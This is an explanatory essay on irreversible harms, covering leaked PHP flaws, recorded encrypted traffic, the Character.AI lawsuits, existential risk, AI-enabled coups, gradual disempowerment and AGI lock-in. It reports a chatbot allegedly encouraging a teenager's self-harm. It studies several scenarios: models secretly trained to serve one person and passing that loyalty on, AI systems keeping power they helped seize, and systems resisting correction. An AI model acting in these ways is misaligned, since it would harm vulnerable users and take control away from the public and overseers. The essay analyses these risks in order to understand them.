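Publishing a fix for a software flaw also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. So people who find a flaw usually tell the developers privately, and everyone keeps quiet until the fix is ready. This arrangement failed in October 2026 for two critical flaws in PHP that let an attacker without a password run commands on a server. Word of them leaked a day before the planned announcement, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026).

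PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, before the leak became public, so at least one attacker had probably found the flaws or heard of them some other way. Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Red Hat and other suppliers also had to check their own products.

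Some organisations temporarily limited access to their sites rather than wait. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among them. They lost some visitors for a short time but could restore access whenever they liked, whereas they could not have taken back data that an intruder had copied.

The defenders seem to have done fairly well in the first days. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported successful mass attacks. This may understate the damage, since a careful intruder can stay hidden for months, and installing the repair does not remove one who is already inside. Arghire also notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. On the same day, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*,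 described a further flaw that would not get an emergency repair.

### Messages that someone has already copied

Replacing a weak encryption method protects only the messages that people send afterwards. Two computers usually set up private communication by agreeing on a secret key over an open connection, relying on a mathematical problem that is too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. But an eavesdropper can record and store the whole exchange. If someone later finds a practical way to solve the problem, the eavesdropper can work out the key and read the old messages, even if the computers changed to a better method years earlier.

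Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can, according to a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning of 2 December quoted in Schneier (2026), *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The immediate reason for the warning was that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. In a joint statement that day, NSA and two other US agencies named no algorithms and said that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

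Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid, and separate from the theoretical attack on newer encryption methods that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. On the same day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and told organisations to move to them much faster.

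There can be reason to hurry even without an immediate threat, because a message sent today may still be sensitive when an attack becomes practical. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old method, and z the years until someone can break it. If x + y is greater than z, eavesdroppers will be able to read some messages while they still matter. The number of years' worth of messages exposed is x + y − z, provided this is no more than y.

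The NCSC wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, about four years from now. Suppose one such system carries information that must stay secret for ten years, and someone can break the old method ten years from now. Four years of messages (10 + 4 − 10) would then be exposed. If the owner finishes the move in one year instead, only one year of messages would be exposed, but nothing the owner does in 2031 could reduce either figure.

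The loss is real only for messages that someone recorded and that stay sensitive for a long time. A bank password will probably have changed by then, but a medical history or the identity of an informant will not. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. The new methods are risky too because cryptographers have studied them for less time, which is why Schneier was at first surprised by the NSA's advice. The NSA now also accepts hybrid connections, which combine an old method with a new one so that an eavesdropper has to break both. This is a sensible precaution because nobody can change how a message was encrypted after it is sent.

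Digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a software update, use similar mathematics but do not have the same problem. A forger has to act while computers still accept the old method, so replacing it in time prevents the harm. Replacement may not always be possible, though, because the NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

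Officials have kept the discovery itself secret, but their warning gave away part of it. Outside experts compared the NSA's lists of approved and unapproved methods and soon had a plausible guess about which family of methods was affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that organisations without solid information will panic and rush their upgrades, which could break important systems. Schneier reports that OpenAI told its researchers to stop working on cryptography, and thinks this will help for only a few months, until open models catch up. His timeline fits AISI's estimate of how far open models lag in hacking, although cryptography is a different skill.

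Keeping the attack secret for even a few months is still useful, because each month that organisations spend upgrading leaves fewer signatures to forge and fewer messages to expose. But secrecy helps only if organisations know enough to act on the warning. Officials could probably name the methods to replace first without explaining how to attack them.

### Which losses last

Dangerous knowledge does irreversible harm when no later defence can protect what it put at risk. A later defence cannot protect messages that have already been recorded. Once an eavesdropper has both the recording and the key, the conversation is no longer secret, and the people involved can only limit what others do with the contents, for example by moving an informant to safety. Some of this harm may already be unavoidable, even though nobody has yet read the messages.

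Most of the danger from a software flaw ends as owners install the repair, although the damage already done remains and machines that nobody updates are still vulnerable. Biological knowledge stays dangerous for longer because the defences are slower. Researchers can develop vaccines and health officials can watch for outbreaks, but manufacturers need months to produce enough doses, and a new virus could spread around the world in that time. The flu papers will therefore stay dangerous until vaccines and treatments can reach people faster than a new virus can, which may take decades or never happen.

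Hands-on skill is the one kind of dangerous knowledge here that people can lose, because it disappears when nobody practises or teaches it. AI could change that if researchers turned such skill into software that coaches a beginner through each movement, or into instructions for a laboratory robot, because anyone could then copy it as easily as a paper. Publishing such a system would be irreversible even if every fact in it had been public for years.

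## Deaths and extinction

Death is irreversible, yet every society permits activities that it knows will kill people. Nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and no government there proposes closing them. People accept these deaths because roads are useful, because they know they can make driving safer whenever they choose, and because each driver's own risk is small enough to weigh against the convenience.

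### A permanent stock and an adjustable flow

The total number of people a practice has killed can never fall, because death is irreversible, but people can usually reduce the number it kills each year. For example, car makers fitted seat belts, governments punished drunk drivers, and a mile of driving in the United States is now about a quarter as deadly as it was in the 1960s.

Deaths can't be reversed, so the size of the permanent loss depends on how fast people respond. If a practice kills *r* people a year, and people take *a* years to notice and *b* years to stop it, then *r* × (*a* + *b*) people die. For example, a practice that kills ten people a year, goes unnoticed for two years and takes another year to stop will kill 30. The provider of a hosted AI system can cut *b* to a day, but *a* may still be long because the cause of a death is rarely clear.

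Some practices cause deaths that people can't prevent even by ending the practice. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, but two decades later more than 2,000 people a year there were still dying of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes and that takes decades to appear.

Being able to reduce the flow of deaths also does not help the person who dies. After a fatal crash, a government can redesign the junction, but only other drivers benefit. The distinction between stock and flow explains why a society can recover from deaths and do better, but it does not show that the deaths were acceptable.

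### The suits against Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app on which people chat with AI characters, many modelled on celebrities or fictional people. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, by suicide that February. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards to keep her son from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

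No court has decided whether the chatbots caused the death. The order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, let part of the case go ahead. It includes Garcia's account, but the judge assumed that account was true only for that ruling, as courts do before the evidence is tested. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

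In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. Not all five concerned a death; one involved a 17-year-old whose chatbot had allegedly encouraged self-harm, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

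A trial might have established how much the app contributed, though separating its influence from others would have been hard. Garcia's complaint described a therapist who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. The settlement ended the case most likely to examine the question.

The company was slow to change its service. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, it announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. It had already added smaller measures, such as messages pointing users to mental health resources. Because it hosted the service, it could have barred minors earlier. Nolan also reports that the families' lawyers worried a sudden cut-off could harm young users who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots, so even a change that can be made in a day may need preparation.

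Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The lawsuits against Character.AI evidently put pressure on the company without any finding against it. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company planned to wind the platform down if it could not sell it. The company has since found a buyer, and wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform would keep running and that no accounts of under-18s would pass to the new owner, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. A service's host can relax its safeguards as easily as tighten them, so the limits on minors will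 last only as long as the owner or the law maintains them.

### What money can price

A settlement can compensate a family for funeral costs, lost income and grief, but it cannot bring back the person who died, who lost the most and receives none of the money.

Governments nevertheless assign monetary values to deaths when they decide which safety measures to require. The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to reduce their risks by enough to prevent, on average, one death among them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The figure has risen with prices and real incomes from $9.1 million for 2012.

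Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, though nobody knows who. The total reflects what they would pay to avoid a very small risk, not a price anyone has put on his or her own life.

An official can then compare this sum with the cost of a rule. Fitting a $20 part to a million cars costs $20 million. If the part would prevent two deaths, the benefit is $28.4 million and the rule is worth having. If it would prevent only one, the official could probably save more lives by spending the money elsewhere.

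The method depends on the risk to each person being small. At the same rate, removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would be worth $14,200 to each person, which many could raise with difficulty. Removing a 1 in 10 chance would be worth $1.42 million, more than most people will ever own. Someone facing certain death might give up everything and still fall far short of $14.2 million. Many people would also refuse any sum offered in return for dying, since they would not be there to spend it. The $14.2 million figure therefore does not measure what people would pay to escape certain death or what they would accept in return for it.

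Applying the $14.2 million figure to the roughly 8.2 billion people alive gives about $116 quadrillion, around a thousand times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that amount, and if everyone died there would be no survivors to compensate.

Putting a price on a small chance of universal death is less absurd. If an experiment had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, avoiding it would be worth $14.20 to each person at the American rate, or about $116 billion for the whole world. (The true total would be lower, because people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety.) But this sum covers only what people would pay to protect their own lives. It treats the experiment as equivalent to an ordinary hazard that kills 8,200 people scattered around the world, because the expected number of deaths is the same. Most people would probably say that the two are not equivalent,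 because what would be left afterwards is different.

### A chatbot with deaths on its record and a model without any

Two cases smaller than extinction prompt conflicting intuitions. One company hosts a chatbot that has contributed to five deaths but can switch it off immediately, while another has published the weights of a model that has harmed nobody so far and can never withdraw them.

As harm, the chatbot is clearly worse. Five people have died, and nothing that later happens to the chatbot will change that.

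Suppose, using invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that someone finds a use for the published model that kills two people a year for 20 years, until defences make that use ineffective. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 2 × 20, or 4. If the company had hosted the model instead, and had noticed the problem and withdrawn the model after a year, the expected number would have been 0.1 × 2 × 1, or 0.2. The other 3.8 expected deaths result from the company's decision to give up the power to withdraw the model.

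On these assumptions, the chatbot is still worse in total, with five actual deaths against four expected ones. The published model would be worse if the danger were a little more likely or lasted a little longer. If the chance were only 2%, giving up the power to withdraw would add 0.76 expected deaths, and the model's benefits to its users might easily outweigh that. The published model may also have no recorded harm partly because nobody has traced any.

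The two cases call for action at different times. A regulator should deal with the chatbot today, because every day of delay may add more deaths. A regulator can do much less about the published model today, and the useful time for caution was before publication. Judging the next release only by the number of deaths earlier models have caused would be a mistake, because a developer can lose the power to respond long before the first death.

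### Defining existential catastrophe

Human extinction would be the worst irreversible harm, leaving nobody alive to regret it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but those affected can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal risk destroys its targets or cripples them irreversibly.

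One person's death is terminal for that person, but the society around them can endure it. A genocide is terminal for a people. Bostrom classed a conventional world war as an endurable risk for humanity, and added that an endurable risk is not necessarily acceptable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and he defined them as risks where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

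In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*). He described the loss of potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, and distinguished human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. An existential risk is one that could cause such a catastrophe, so people can live with one for decades without the catastrophe happening.

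The two definitions could classify an AI catastrophe differently. If AI systems killed everyone and then built their own civilisation, intelligent life from Earth would still exist, so under Bostrom's wording the event would be an existential catastrophe only if it had curtailed that life's potential. Ord's wording names humanity, but he explained that he did not mean to exclude the value of animals or of humanity's successors. Under either definition, the classification depends largely on whether the AI civilisation would contain anything of value. Here, an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

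### Extinction ends learning

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much larger than the difference between no disaster and the one that kills 99%. The worse disaster kills only another 1% of people, but the lesser one would leave about 82 million alive, nearly the population of Germany. If they could feed themselves and rebuild, they could find out what had happened, outlaw whatever had caused it, and make every later choice about how people should live, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do any of this.

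Societies have mostly learned to manage dangers by living through them. The Character.AI suits brought restrictions on minors' use of the app, an investigation by senators and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, all after people had died. Economists use the term "learning by doing" for discovering a technology's dangers by using it at scale. This can cause terrible harm, but it works as long as people survive to act on what they learn. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to identify the danger and pay for prevention before any such disaster had happened.

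People can learn something about a disaster that has never happened. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists investigated the risk by calculation. Astronomers estimate the risk from giant asteroids partly by studying smaller impacts. Tests on today's AI systems may likewise provide some evidence about stronger ones, but they could miss changes in behavior that appear only once a system is able to resist correction. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent system whose designers give it a mistaken goal that it has the power to pursue at everyone's expense. If they made the same mistake in a weak system, they could correct it after seeing the result.

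Humanity's survival so far is also poor evidence that its choices have been safe. However large the risks were, anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinction in it. Ordinary accident statistics do not have this problem, since other people survive to count the accidents.

This argument could rule out too much. Someone can imagine a route to extinction from almost any new technology, so a rule against every imaginable route would forbid nearly everything, including technologies that could prevent deaths. Bostrom thought that decisions should rest on the best current estimate of the probability, and that stronger versions of the precautionary principle easily become "unreasonably simplistic". When the estimated chance of extinction is more than negligible, the fact that extinction ends learning is a reason to look harder for evidence beforehand and to demand more of it, but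 it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

### Options with nobody left to use them

Option value seems to depend on there being someone who could use the option. If everyone died, nobody would be frustrated by the loss of later choices, so it may seem odd to count that loss among the harms of extinction.

The value of keeping options open is counted before the decision, when there are people who have those options and could lose them. A patient deciding on an operation with a 5% chance of death can reasonably ask whether the surgeon could do a scan first, because the scan might show that she doesn't need the operation. Being able to wait for the scan is valuable to her now, even though she would not be alive to regret the operation if it killed her. In the same way, people deciding whether to run a technology that might kill everyone can value the chance to test it first, even though nobody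 would be left to miss that chance if it did.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define such a catastrophe ex post, by how things turn out, or ex ante, by how an event affects humanity's prospects at the time. People making decisions have to use the ex ante definition because they don't yet know the outcome.

A better version of the objection is that adding a separate sum for lost options counts the same future twice. Choices matter largely because of the lives people lead by making them, so someone who has counted all the good that extinction would destroy has already counted the value of those choices. This is correct, and it means option value shouldn't be added as an extra penalty for extinction. It belongs in the comparison between acting now and acting after a test, as the improvement that the test makes possible.

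The size of that loss depends on who counts. If only people now alive matter, extinction is a little worse than losing 99% of them, and the value of a statistical life captures much of what is wrong with a small risk of extinction. If future generations matter too, the loss includes everyone who would have lived, and Bostrom noted that its size then depends on whether and how much people discount later benefits. The argument about learning holds either way, because even someone who cares only about the living has a reason to test first when a mistake could leave nobody alive to correct it.

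The objection does not apply to a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, because those people could still want the choices they had lost.

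## Control that entrenches itself

A dictator who took power in a coup could usually undo it quickly by resigning. The loss lasts for everyone else because the dictator does not want to give up power and can stop others from trying to reverse the coup. Publishing a model's weights or causing a death is irreversible for a different reason, because nobody has the power to restore what was lost.

Losing control also makes other harms harder to repair. In June, when US officials thought Claude Fable 5 was dangerous, they could order Anthropic to restrict it. If the people who ran a dangerous model also ran the government, nobody could give such an order, and a mistake that might have lasted weeks could last for decades.

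Lock-in is a state of affairs that keeps itself in place and resists later correction. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions, including a broader one that covers any feature of the world that will very probably last for a very long time. That would cover the Moon's orbit, even though nobody is acting to preserve it. The physicist Jess Riedel used a much narrower definition, which requires a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world order, with values that never change. The definition used here requires something that resists correction, but it doesn't require a world ruler, and it allows lock-in to be partial or temporary.

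### Seizing power without soldiers

People who seize power have always needed many helpers, and the helpers could refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel army units took over Berlin, but civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day.

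Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, police officers, officials and military planners.
2. Governments and armies adopt them, because they are cheaper or because rival countries are doing the same.
3. A head of state, a general or a company executive gains control over enough of these systems.
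4. That person uses them to take power and then to govern, and no longer needs the people who might have refused.

The third step could happen in several ways. A leader might openly insist that the systems obey him personally. Engineers might secretly train a model to serve one person, and the model could pass that hidden loyalty to later models it helps build. Or a company might keep its strongest system to itself and use it to plan a seizure of power, while nobody outside had a comparable system.

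The third step is also the most doubtful. Many people build, test, buy and install military systems, and any of them could raise the alarm or refuse, as soldiers might have done before. Rival organisations with similar AI could also resist. These obstacles are serious if someone openly demands personal loyalty, but weaker if the loyalty is hidden, because a handful of engineers might be enough to build it in and testers might not find it.

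According to a comment on the coups post, a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but the public would lose control whether the plotter or the AI ended up in power.

### How dictatorships end

The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes since the Second World War had lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. In a later dataset, Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About half of the regime changes they recorded replaced one autocracy with another, so the fall of a dictatorship often does not return control to the public.

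In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The last column below is a conjecture about how AI might change each way of losing power, and does not come from his data.

| How the dictator fell | Number | Share | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% | Fewer insiders would command armed people |
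| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Automated forces would not refuse to fire |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | The ruler would depend less on public cooperation |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Surveillance would expose more plots |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Little, unless AI also gave the ruler a military lead |

As a rough illustration, suppose a dictator has a 6% chance each year of falling in one of these ways, for an average wait of about 17 years. If AI prevented coups and changed nothing else, the yearly chance would drop to about 2% and the average wait would rise to about 50 years. If only foreign intervention remained, the chance would be about 0.3% and the wait about 300 years. No person rules for that long, so the last figure applies only to a regime that can also pass on power without a struggle.

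This arithmetic probably overstates the change. Opponents who could no longer stage a coup might turn to another method. Fear of a coup also makes rulers share power and listen to bad news, and a ruler without that fear might make worse mistakes. Svolik's count of 303 also leaves out dictators who died in office or left according to the rules.

Still, a regime doesn't have to last forever to do irreversible harm. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, and the governments of China and North Korea have already lasted longer, so most adults who saw those regimes begin died under them.

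### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and one that relies on human police officers has to avoid giving orders they would refuse.

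Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken both kinds of influence as it replaced human labour and judgement. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to firms that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. Where an institution already profits from something bad for people, AI would help it profit from it more efficiently.

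Kulveit and colleagues also expect the problem to spread from one part of society to another. Companies that grew rich on AI could lobby for weaker rules, which would make them richer. Remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could afford to eat, but they'd depend on the government more than it depended on them. In the milder outcome, people have plenty of money but little influence. In the worse one, they can't compete with AI for land and energy and struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

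Their historical evidence is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil money or similar income, needs less from its citizens, and is often less accountable to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one, so institutions that arose partly because a government needed its citizens can survive when it needs them less. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Oil states also still need people to staff their offices and armies, so they are an imperfect guide to a state that doesn't need people for those jobs.

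Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow this, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a related point in a Harvard lecture in October, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said that someone who had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is, but admitted that his view could prove wrong.

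Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. Whether resistance would succeed probably depends on its timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people have the most power to resist early on, when they have lost the least and have the least reason to complain. Jedlička also expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could be enough to set off major social conflict.

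### Goals that do not drift

Human institutions change partly because their members do. Founders die, their successors disagree about what they meant, and officials pursue their own careers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it technically possible to prevent such change.

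Finnveden and colleagues' first premise is that an institution's goals could be stored digitally in detail and preserved perfectly, since a computer can keep many copies of a file, compare them and correct any that have changed. The second is that AI systems built to pursue those goals could do the institution's work without aging or growing disillusioned. If a new situation raised a question about what the goals meant, the institution could run a stored copy of the original system to resolve it. The last premise is that no outsider could overthrow the institution, which might be true if it had most of the world's economic and military power behind it. They conclude that such an institution could very probably pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

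They claim only that this would be feasible. For it to happen, somebody would have to want it, gain worldwide dominance, and know how to give an AI exactly the intended goals, which developers can't yet do reliably. A goal written for one century would also have to guide decisions that its writers never imagined. The stored copy could help, but it would be advising on a world it did not know.

The time span is also demanding, since an institution has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its chance of failing in an average year is below about one in 1.4 million. Extra copies protect against accidental damage, but they all share any mistake in the original. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in in his essays about why this century might matter more than any other, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed it as a weak point and called his own treatment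 "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues later supplied much of the missing detail. Their conclusion about millions of years is still speculative, but far less would have to go right for such an institution to last several centuries, which would be effectively permanent for anyone living under it.

### Petrol cars and light-water reactors

Economists used the term lock-in for technologies before anyone applied it to AI. In 1989 W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology could win through early luck. Suppose half of all car buyers value a petrol car at 10 points and a steam car at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each earlier sale of one type adds a point to its value, because more garages service it. Once petrol leads by three sales, even people who prefer steam value a petrol car one point more than a steam car. Everyone then buys petrol, and its lead keeps growing.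 If a few people who preferred steam had happened to buy first, steam could have won.

American manufacturers built about 4,200 cars in 1900. Fewer than a quarter ran on petrol, and the rest ran on steam or electricity. Robin Cowan (1990) described a similar pattern in nuclear power. The US Navy chose light-water reactors, which ordinary water cools, because they suited submarines. The first large American civilian power station then used the same type, manufacturers gained experience with it, and most of the world's reactors are now light-water. Cowan argued that another design might have been better if it had received the same early investment.

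Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in was common. They separated cases where an early choice persists but does no harm, cases where people later regret a choice that was reasonable at the time, and cases where people did not switch to a better option even though they could have known about it and switching would have been worth the cost. They argued that only the last kind is a real market failure, and they found few convincing examples. The usual story about the QWERTY keyboard, for instance, relied on weak evidence that a rival layout was faster. The reactor case is hard to settle because nobody knows how well the alternatives would have worked with equal investment.

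The petrol car shows that people can escape an entrenched technology. More than one in five new cars sold worldwide in 2024 was electric, counting plug-in hybrids, after battery prices fell and governments offered subsidies and tightened emission rules. Escape took about a century, and much of the carbon dioxide from those years is still in the air. Governments could help because car and oil companies lobbied them hard but did not control them. If control of the government itself became entrenched, no such outside power would be left to help people escape.

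### Steps that add up

Suppose a country has 20 tax offices, and each year one of them replaces its staff with AI. The first few could easily change back, because the other offices could lend experienced people to train new staff. Once the last office has switched, there is nobody left to lend, even though each decision was reversible when an office made it.

Each decision saved money at once and removed only a small part of the country's ability to go back, so no office manager had an obvious reason to refuse. Refusing would have achieved little unless the other managers refused too. If a successful return were certain at first and each decision reduced the remaining chance by 1%, the chance would be about 37% after 100 decisions and about 5% after 300, although no single decision would have lowered it by more than one percentage point.

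*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single defining event, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Jedlička describes a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compared it to slowly boiling a frog. In either scenario, people would probably blame the final shock, even though earlier disruptions had removed the means of recovering from it.

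This argument can justify refusing almost anything, since nearly any first step can begin a series. Most series don't end in disaster, because people notice the harm and stop. The argument is strong only when each step makes the next one easier or going back harder, for example by destroying skills, and when nobody is measuring the total. One remedy is to measure it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, wants governments to require reports on how much of their own AI development companies have automated.

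### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November the argument over giving up control became a public quarrel among AI companies. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far surpass human intelligence. She compared the reasoning to the case for self-driving cars. Supporters think that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, insisting on human control leads to avoidable deaths.

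Executives at other companies had already objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had often argued publicly for human control, and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Later that day, Amodei himself replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he also called handing governance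 to AI "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He was open to limits on using AI to build the next AI systems, and to slowing some deployments while people adapted to losing jobs.

Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, several of which Mills had listed. In February Amodei had said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, perhaps following human values. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

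The remarks about safety-critical cases fit Amodei's category of tasks. The essay is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding who gets what is much of what governments do, although he presented the idea as one possibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, judged the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The public statements don't settle what Anthropic's staff believe, and the rivals who criticised the idea compete with Anthropic for customers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

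The distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful but incomplete, because tasks can add up to governing. Automating one tax office is a task, but a country that has automated every tax office, court registry and police control room has changed how it is governed, even if nobody proposed that.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published five days after Amodei's reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such limits would address the total, which rules about separate tasks miss, but they would work only if the companies could measure capability and trust each other to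 stop. Mowshowitz argued that no company had a workable plan for keeping control of superintelligent AI, and that every alternative to a handover was worse, except not building it.

Ball thought many people in the industry expected a handover without wanting one, a "silent consensus" that he said he despised. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quoted an employee of a large AI company who said a handover was not his preferred outcome but he could see no other option. Such a belief could help to bring the handover about, because people who think an outcome is certain have little reason to refuse the next step towards it.

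### Whether any order has been permanent

No known political order has lasted forever. Pharaohs ruled Egypt for about 3,000 years, with long periods of division and foreign rule. Japan's imperial house has lasted well over a thousand years, though others held the real power for much of that time. Both titles survived much longer than any one arrangement of control.

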